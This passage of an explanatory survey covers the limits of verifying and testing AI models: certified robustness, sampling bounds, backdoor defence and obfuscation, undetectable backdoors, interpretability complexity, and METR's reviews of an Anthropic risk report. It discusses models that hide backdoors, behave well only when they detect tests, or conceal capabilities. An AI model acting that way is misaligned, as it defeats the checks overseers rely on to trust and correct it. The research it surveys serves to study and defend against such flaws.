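where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The reason is that moving x by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the leading class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above ½ as long as d is less than R.

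Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. The proof makes no assumptions about f's architecture, and the computation consists of running f once per noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as correctly classified within a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's roughly 150,000 colour values, shifts each value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

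The guarantee applies to g, so f may still fail on inputs near x. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs f many times per answer and is usually less accurate because of the noise. Each certificate also covers only one input and those near it. Voting works well when there are a few classes, but a language model rarely produces the same long text twice, so a developer would first have to sort its outputs into classes.

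### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and the softmax adds exponentials. Their inputs are also harder to describe. There are too many texts to try one by one, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) recommends using sets of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern.

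Researchers who work with the weights usually let the numbers that represent each token vary within a small region. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to the whole of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million. For GPT-2, the property concerns the next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The method verified this property for 20 of 50 samples when the region had a radius of 0.002.

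However, this method relies on a safety factor to avoid wrong "safe" results. With a factor of 1.5, it verified 54% of the samples. With a factor of 2, tests using random samples and deliberate attacks on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny no longer found any wrong results. Such tests can't rule them out, so this is a weaker guarantee than the proofs CROWN gives for ReLU networks.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared parts of GPT-2 with simpler networks that researchers use to interpret it. By verifying one layer at a time, they obtained sound bounds on how far the two could differ when words are replaced by synonyms. They also verified some of these components for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. The bounds apply to individual components, and Ladner and Althoff say that the verifiers cannot yet handle a full model.

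One proposal for combining proofs about separate blocks of a model is to give each block a box of allowed inputs. If every block's outputs fit inside the next block's box, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. So far the outputs don't fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box that the verifier can handle is about five times too small. Part of the difficulty lies in GPT-2 itself. For 21% of sentences, replacing a single word with a synonym changes the model's predicted next token, so no verifier can prove that its prediction is robust to synonym replacement on those sentences.

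Another approach is to verify a short program that does the same job as a transformer. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, use C-RASP, a language based on counting that captures much of what transformers can learn. For example, a program with four rules recognises balanced brackets:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
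3. Record a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets.
4. Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

The tool translates such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has mature verifiers. It can then check whether a program accepts any string, or whether two programs accept the same strings. A successful proof covers strings of every length, which none of the methods based on small boxes can do. The general problem is undecidable, so the tool cannot succeed on every program, but on the benchmarks, finding and verifying each program took at most 300 seconds.

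These proofs cover only the program. Jiang and colleagues build it from examples of accepted and rejected strings, because existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised models. Applying the result to a trained transformer would still require a proof that the transformer and the program agree on every input.

### The distance to frontier models

Leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, 8,000 times as many as GPT-2, and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer, on which the best established tool left many instances unsolved.

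Faster hardware and better bounds may narrow this gap, but the properties verified today would still differ in kind from a safety property such as "this model will not deceive its users." That property covers every conversation, and whether a statement is deceptive depends on whether it is true and arguably on what the model internally represents as true. Nobody knows how to express this as a box of inputs and a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. The GPT-2 result concerns one token at a time, but a deceptive answer may consist of hundreds of tokens that are each unremarkable on their own.

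Robustness is not a substitute either, because it only requires a model to respond in the same way to similar inputs. A model that reliably gives the same false answer is robust.

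## How much can testing prove, and can a flaw be hidden from it?

Developers can test a model that is far too large for any verifier, because testing only requires running it. Tests that leave some inputs out cannot prove that φ always holds, but random tests can show that violations are rare. The number of tests needed does not depend on the model's size or complexity, but the test inputs need to come from the same source as the real ones. A deliberately hidden flaw can also be rare enough to escape any feasible number of tests.

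### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system violates φ on a share p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them pass is

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.**

If the failure rate p is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is at most e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is smaller for any larger p. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 0.3% for a thousand trials. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above that limit, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, since that probability also depends on how plausible a high rate was before testing.

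Raising the confidence level to 99.9% only raises the limit to 6.9/n. A single failure in n trials raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. These limits don't depend on the number of possible inputs, which is 10⁴⁷⁰ for prompts of 100 tokens, or on the number of weights. A model with a trillion parameters needs no more trials than a tiny one, although each trial takes more compute.

The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate people will accept. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that society will demand at most one failure in a billion operations from high-impact systems. Even at that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days. Showing that a system meets this standard takes three billion trials without a failure, which would take 35 days at 1,000 trials a second. If each trial is an hour-long agent task, the trials would take 342,000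 years of running time, or one year on 342,000 parallel copies. Sampling alone cannot estimate such rare failures from fewer runs, but methods that examine the weights may be able to.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures if people use the system often enough. If a tester runs as many trials as there will be real uses and sees no failures, the 95% limit still allows three failures in deployment. To push the chance of any failure below 5%, the tester needs about 60 times as many clean trials as uses. That may be practical for a system with a few thousand uses, but not for a popular chatbot.

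### When real inputs differ from test inputs

The limit of 3/n applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a model mishandles every request in a certain regional language, and only one test prompt in ten billion is in that language. Three billion trials will probably show no failures. If the developer then releases the model in a region where a tenth of requests are in that language, it will mishandle a tenth of all requests there.

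In general, if some inputs are up to k times as common in deployment as in testing, the limit rises from 3/n to 3k/n. Here k is a billion, so the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. Testers rarely know k, and no finite k exists if deployment includes inputs that the tests could never produce.

People who are trying to make a model fail can raise k enormously by searching for the rare inputs on which it fails. A model that can tell tests from real use could also behave well only in tests. Yao goes further and argues that highly capable systems with misaligned objectives will themselves seek out edge cases, so that every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to distrust average failure rates for a system that is known to be misaligned. For other systems, the argument depends on assuming misalignment, which the tests are meant to detect.

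The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester detects every failure. A thousand prompts from ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten trials. If the tester, or a model that grades the outputs, detects only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 30/n.

It also matters whether the tests are chosen before or after the system is finished. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests there is a system that passes all of them and is still catastrophically unsafe, because it can behave well on the tested inputs and badly on one other input. This is a problem for published test sets, which developers can train on. A tester can avoid it by drawing random inputs after the system is finished. The tests will still miss a system that fails on a single input, but the limit they put on its failure rate will be correct.

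### Does the hardness survive a tolerance for error?

Yao argues that verification stays intractable even when some errors are acceptable. On this view, the hardness of verification matters even to people who don't insist on perfection, and even if testing can establish low failure rates with a reasonable amount of work.

The argument starts with a proof that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. Yao uses essentially the same reduction as from SAT to toy programs. The system reads true-or-false values for a formula's m variables and acts safely only if those values make the formula true.

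To allow for errors, Yao observes that any system of this kind that is not perfectly safe fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so its failure rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. If the tolerance ε is smaller than that, only a perfectly safe system can meet it, and the problem is as hard as before. The proof is correct, but a tolerance this small does not allow a single failing input.

The intractable region shrinks as systems grow, contrary to Yao's claim that it includes a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. That tolerance is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m, the number of variables in the formula, is at most 29, and a computer can check all of the roughly 537 million assignments to 29 variables. With 100 variables, the theorem covers only tolerances below about 10⁻³⁰.

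Random sampling works for the larger tolerances. For example, 20 billion random trials are enough to distinguish a failure rate of at most one in a billion from one of at least two in a billion, with less than a 5% chance of error. Deciding exactly which side of a threshold a rate falls on is still hard, for the same reason that counting a network's unsafe inputs is hard, but few people need that much precision.

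Yao also offers a general theorem meant to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to every positive error tolerance. According to the theorem, systems with an error of at most ε occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training would practically never find one. To prove this, Yao chooses a tolerance δ smaller than ε and treats the systems that meet ε as a subset of those that meet δ. This is backwards, because any system that meets the stricter tolerance δ also meets ε.

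The conclusion also conflicts with the theorem's own assumption that the error changes continuously with the weights. If any system in the interior of the space has an error below ε, all sufficiently similar systems do too, and together they occupy a positive volume. Yao's experiment is consistent with this. Of 50,000 random linear policies, a small but nonzero share (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

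Another of Yao's theorems holds up better. Learning about a disaster that occurs with probability p requires more than about 1/p independent samples from the real world. The 3/n limit comes from the same relationship, in which the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p, not exponentially. But nobody can stage a million realistic trials of how a system would behave in an event like a new pandemic, and more computing power would not make that possible.

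### A trilemma for verifiers that only ask questions

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Half of the argument rests on the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem. If P ≠ NP, that half alone is enough to prove the claim. The other half is that a tractable verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an unsafe system may behave exactly like a safe one on all of them. Agarwal presents this lack of evidence as an independent barrier that would remain even if P = NP.

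The example is a family of simple systems, each with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. A system reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls a system aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that range cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

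Agarwal turns this into a lower bound. A verifier's n queries divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, so at least one interval has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that interval. All systems with θ in the interval respond identically to every query, so a sound verifier has to reject them all. It therefore rejects aligned systems across a range of θ that is at least

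**1/(2(n + 1))**

wide. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the verifier rejects every system with θ between 0 and 0.05. In this example, that is nearly every aligned system.

However, the proof places the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries. A verifier normally receives the specification, so it knows where the boundary is. For a boundary of 0.05, it can make a single query at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the verifier rejects the system, which is a mistake only if θ is exactly 0.05.

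The bigger problem is that Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, including its parameters, but the proof counts only queries. In the proof, two systems with the same outputs on every tested input must therefore get the same verdict. But a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and tractable for the whole family, and doesn't need to run the system.

This also undermines the claim that the barrier about evidence would remain even if P = NP. A white-box verifier works from the weights, not from a sample of outputs, so if P = NP it could check a ReLU network exactly against a linear specification in polynomial time. For white-box verifiers, the trilemma therefore amounts to the hardness results for networks and programs.

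Agarwal's argument is sound for black-box verifiers when the systems can be arbitrary functions. A customer who rents a model over the internet cannot rule out a bad response to an untested prompt. But the customer may only need to know how often bad responses occur. The system with θ = 0.04 outputs 0 on 4% of inputs and the one with θ = 0.06 does so on 6%, so about 1,300 random inputs are enough to tell them apart with 95% reliability.

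### Defending against a hidden flaw

Random testing is weakest against someone who deliberately hides a flaw. A backdoor is a change that makes a system misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger, and behave normally on almost all others. If only one input in 10³⁰ activates the backdoor, any feasible number of random tests will almost certainly miss it.

Researchers then at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, studied what a defender can do instead. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The systems are functions that output 0 or 1, and both players know the class these functions belong to.

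1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives a different output from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

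The defender has white-box access and can draw random inputs from the distribution. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability whatever the attacker does.

The defender only has to judge one input at a time while the system is in use, which is easier than verifying the system. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because nobody can guarantee finding a backdoor by examining a model without a suspicious input to start from. A successful defender can block the trigger when it arrives, but this does not certify that the model is safe.

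The trigger has to be random and come after f, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. For example, the functions might be those that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, they could choose the f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess.

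Under the current rules, Agarwal's threshold functions are easy to defend if inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Two thresholds that disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs are at most ε apart, and the trigger lies between them. The defender can read the threshold of the function it receives and raise an alarm if the input is within ε of it. This always catches the trigger and raises a false alarm on at most a fraction 2ε of normal inputs.

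### The link to learning

A defender with unlimited computing power can use a general method, which is to record the given function's outputs on random inputs and use them to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual output. If ε is small, most samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the predictions reflect the normal function f even when the defender has received f*.

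How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible combination. For threshold functions it is 1, since no threshold function can output 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. If functions in a class can label d inputs in every possible combination, the attacker can concentrate the distribution on those inputs and change one label, and the defender cannot infer the original label from the others.

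The method therefore works best against very rare backdoors, which random tests are least likely to find. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the general guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general method also takes exponential time.

A tractable defence exists for any efficiently learnable class, meaning one where a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a close approximation to any function in the class. The defender learns approximations from fresh samples and combines them by vote, as before.

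The converse fails, so defence can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No algorithm can learn these functions efficiently, but they can be defended because the attacker has no f* close enough to f. The functions take too much space to write down, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, would provide a practical example.

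Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the input bits are random, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it ends at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million.

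Let j and k be the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in f and f*. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along either path reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* differ on that input too. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ of the total, so j + k must be at least 60. Because the trigger is random, j is almost certainly below 30, which forces k above 30. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no test runs on other inputs.

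### Where defence fails

Christiano and colleagues call the check on the tree's depth a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function computes its output. Obfuscation can defeat such defences. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, no efficient procedure can tell their rewritten versions apart. If such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender of any kind can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so the result also applies to sufficiently general classes of networks.

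| Class of functions | Is there an efficient defence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently learnable classes | Yes | The defender can learn approximations and let them vote |
| Polynomial-size decision trees with random input bits | Yes | The trigger ends at an unusually deep leaf |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | Open in 2024 | Learning them is hard under a cryptographic assumption, but defence may be easier |
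| All polynomial-size circuits | No, if one-way functions and obfuscators exist | Obfuscation can hide the change |

Mechanistic defences can fail even without cryptography. One such defence checks whether any gate in a formula receives an unusual combination of inputs when the trigger arrives. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple two-variable formula only on the trigger, but every gate receives every combination of inputs with a probability of at least 1/8, so no combination is unusual. A defender might still succeed by simplifying the formula first, because rewriting it in an equivalent form exposes the rare case.

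The motive for this work is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. In this analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is a situation that rarely occurs in training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger is chosen at random. When a deceptive model misbehaves would depend on its training and architecture, and nothing guarantees that those occasions are random. Defences based on learning are also suspect, since a learning process produced the deceptive model.

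However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though it may produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. Developers also have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build f* could easily find the trigger. Training records might help similarly, but Christiano and colleagues leave this to future research.

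### Removing a flaw without finding it

Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 that, for some kinds of task, a defender with only black-box access to a model can obtain reliable outputs from it without determining whether it contains a backdoor.

For example, suppose a system should report whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions of a bit string is odd or even, and it is right on 99% of strings. A user can get the result for a string x without trusting the system's output on x. The user chooses a random string r, makes a second string by flipping each bit of x where r has a 1, and runs the system on r and the second string. The user takes the result for x to be "even" if the two outputs match and "odd" if they differ. Each of the two strings is completely random on its own, so even if x is a trigger, both outputs are right with a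 probability of at least 98%. Repeating the procedure with new random strings and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues have efficient methods of this sort for tasks where the correct function is close to a linear function or a polynomial. They can also produce an entire clean model for another class of tasks. An earlier method by Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir removes certain backdoors from models that satisfy a smoothness condition, much as randomised smoothing protects against small changes to an input.

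The methods for near-linear and near-polynomial tasks work because the defender knows the general form of the correct function and can use it to combine results on random inputs into a result for x. Nobody knows a comparable rule for conversation, so a defender can't reconstruct the right answer to a medical question from a chatbot's answers to two random strings of text.

### Undetectable flaws and the limits of filters

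Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, if one-way functions exist, a developer can give a model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a certain class of deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the weights of backdoored models from those of honest ones. Assuming lattice problems are hard, only the developer can exploit these backdoors efficiently. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist (puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve), some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

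These theorems show that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. They matter most to someone who receives a model from a developer they don't trust, because an inspection that finds no flaw doesn't prove that the model has none.

Their assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, and some cryptography has recently turned out to be weaker than people believed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

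The announcement gives no reason to doubt that one-way functions exist, because breaking one scheme removes only one candidate and the post-quantum standards supply others. It also doesn't weaken the lattice assumption, since Anthropic and OpenAI say that the post-quantum standards don't have the same weaknesses and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

Those papers do weaken some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that they contain a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for the security of those lattices. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that problems on unstructured lattices are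 hard. If that assumption failed too, their flawed models would be just as hard to distinguish from honest ones, but other people might be able to exploit the flaws.

Time-lock puzzles and obfuscation are less certain. The original time-lock puzzle depends on arithmetic with a product of two large primes, and the obfuscator that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed in 2021 depends partly on elliptic curves. Neither belongs to the post-quantum standards, and outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses extend to either one without knowing which algorithms are affected. If they do, the theorems about filters and circuits would remain valid, but other constructions would have to support their assumptions.

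### An outside review of a risk report

When neither proof nor testing can settle whether a model is safe, developers combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Part of the argument is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. As evidence, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

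Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which resembles a backdoor, and claims that the expected harm from it is low. It acknowledges that this kind of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, test inputs differ from real ones in a way that models can detect, and passing any number of tests puts no upper bound on failures in real use.

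METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

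An argument from limited capabilities covers more than sampling behaviour does, because a model that is unable to carry out a catastrophic attack will not do so on any input, including those nobody tested. However, evaluators also measure capabilities by testing, and a model might hide what it can do. Anthropic argues that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely but lists them among its report's limitations. The argument from limited capabilities also weakens as models become more capable, whereas evidence about alignment would not have to.

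Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

In November, METR reviewed a different section of the same report with much more access, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

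## Does access to a network's internals make checking easier?

A developer who has the weights could look for the mechanism that would cause a rare or hidden flaw that random tests would miss. The hardness results for ReLU networks already assume the verifier has the weights, so access alone does not make verification tractable. It could still help if the network's behaviour has a short explanation, and finding and checking that explanation takes less work than checking the network directly.

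### Explaining a single decision

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if 4a + 2b + c is at least 3, where a, b and c are 1 or 0 depending on whether the applicant has a steady job, owns a home and has savings. An applicant with a job and a home but no savings scores 6. Without the job the score would be 2, so changing that one input reverses the decision. The job is also a sufficient reason for the approval, since it guarantees a score of at least 4. For any linear model, a program can find the smallest set of changes that reverses a decision, or the smallest sufficient reason for it, by ranking the inputs by weight. In a ReLU network, the effect of one input depends on which units the other inputs switch on, so no such ranking exists.

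*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard these questions are for linear models, ReLU networks and a type of decision diagram that includes decision trees, all with binary inputs.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes to the input reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
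| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ2P-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A proposed reason for a decision lists features of the input and must guarantee the same decision for every input that shares them, so checking it is a verification problem. Finding a short reason adds further difficulty, and is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as transparent. Counting exactly how many inputs a model accepts is equally hard for linear models and networks, but only linear models have an efficient method for approximating the count to any desired accuracy.

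Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. Ordinary complexity classes cannot separate the two, since these questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer classification does show a difference when the weights have limited precision. If an unproved assumption about the finer classes holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that people will understand an answer just because a computer can find it quickly.

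A rule can explain many decisions at once, for example "if income is above 50,000 and debt is below 10,000, the model approves". Programs that extract such rules from networks often rely on random samples, so a rule may have exceptions that the samples missed. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds without exception is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. This is unsurprising, because such a rule is a specification, with a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Extracting a rule gives a verifier a property worth checking but does not reduce the work of checking it.

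### Searching for circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a small set of units that produces the behaviour on its own when the rest of the network is switched off. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many versions of this search for networks with fully connected layers:

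| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u units that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Find at most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u units that carry one input's output over to other inputs when their activations are copied across | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u units that include a member of every circuit for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
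| Check that removing any k units from a given group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the circuits that reproduce the output | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size, plus one unit that it cannot do without | P | Open |
| Find units that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | P | Open |

For a known input, we can check a proposed circuit by running it, so the search for one is in NP and a SAT solver can attempt it. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking it is hard. The problem remains hard when restricted to shallow networks, few inputs or very small circuits.

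Allowing approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty either. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, and none can meet every percentage margin a user might choose. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results alone don't exclude a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary.

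The second-to-last task in the table is tractable because it does not require the circuit to be small. The output is right with every unit on and normally wrong with every unit off. So if the units are switched off one at a time in a fixed order, at some point switching off one more changes the output from right to wrong. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a network with a million units. The units still on just before that point form a circuit that works but fails without the next unit to be switched off. However, the circuit may contain hundreds of thousands of units that contribute nothing.

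Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain why circuits often reproduce a model's behaviour on test data but fail on other inputs. The best-known automated method tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding circuits of this looser kind. The explanation is plausible, though a fast method can also fail on easy instances because it is a poor method. Trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier. This is an empirical question, and Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it.

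Two tractable checks may be useful in practice. Finding units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another only requires running the network on both sets. If the group of units in the redundancy check is small, a program can try every combination. For 20 units and one input, this takes about a million runs.

### Circuits with a proof

One remedy for unreliable circuits is to verify them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start from the whole network and try to remove one component at a time. After each removal, they place the original network and the remaining circuit side by side with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a small region. They leave the component out if the proof succeeds.

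Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of testing each removal on sample inputs. On four image tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the limit throughout the region, while all the verified circuits did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. For a classifier of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 components instead of 16.5. However, finding each one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

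Removing components one at a time can also stop before reaching the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit with three components, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and whose output is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one component gives the wrong result, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the x₂ component, which gives the right result by itself. They also give conditions under which this cannot happen, and a slower method that approaches the smallest circuit.

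In this approach, the verifier has to analyse the full network together with the circuit, so the explanation does not reduce the computation needed for verification. The method therefore works only on networks of sizes that verifiers can already handle.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy. If such a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, one proof is to run it on all 17 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy. A more compact proof uses knowledge of how the model works. Its attention layer gives larger numbers more attention, and the model outputs the number with the most attention. A program can therefore check how the model's weights handle small groups of numbers and assume the worst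 case for everything else.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 versions of a proof on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds on the models' accuracy. A proof's length and tightness can therefore be used to measure how good an explanation is. The main obstacle was that a trained network's weights deviate from the mechanism in many small, patternless ways. These deviations mostly cancel out, but a short proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up, and this worst-case error grows with every step of the computation.

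Later that year, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The attempt at a proof also exposed gaps in explanations from earlier research, which had seemed adequate but gave no useful guarantee. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues then studied networks that add numbers on a clock face. They found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral, with each unit supplying roughly one rectangle under the curve.

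These savings are modest, and the networks are tiny. A threefold speed-up over trying every input is no help with a language model.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also studied the backdoor game, proposes accepting an estimate instead of requiring a proof. An explanation would describe whatever structure a network has, and an algorithm would treat the remaining details as random and assume that they cancel out as random numbers do.

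The plan depends on surprising behaviour always having a cause that someone could describe. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits (networks of logic gates).

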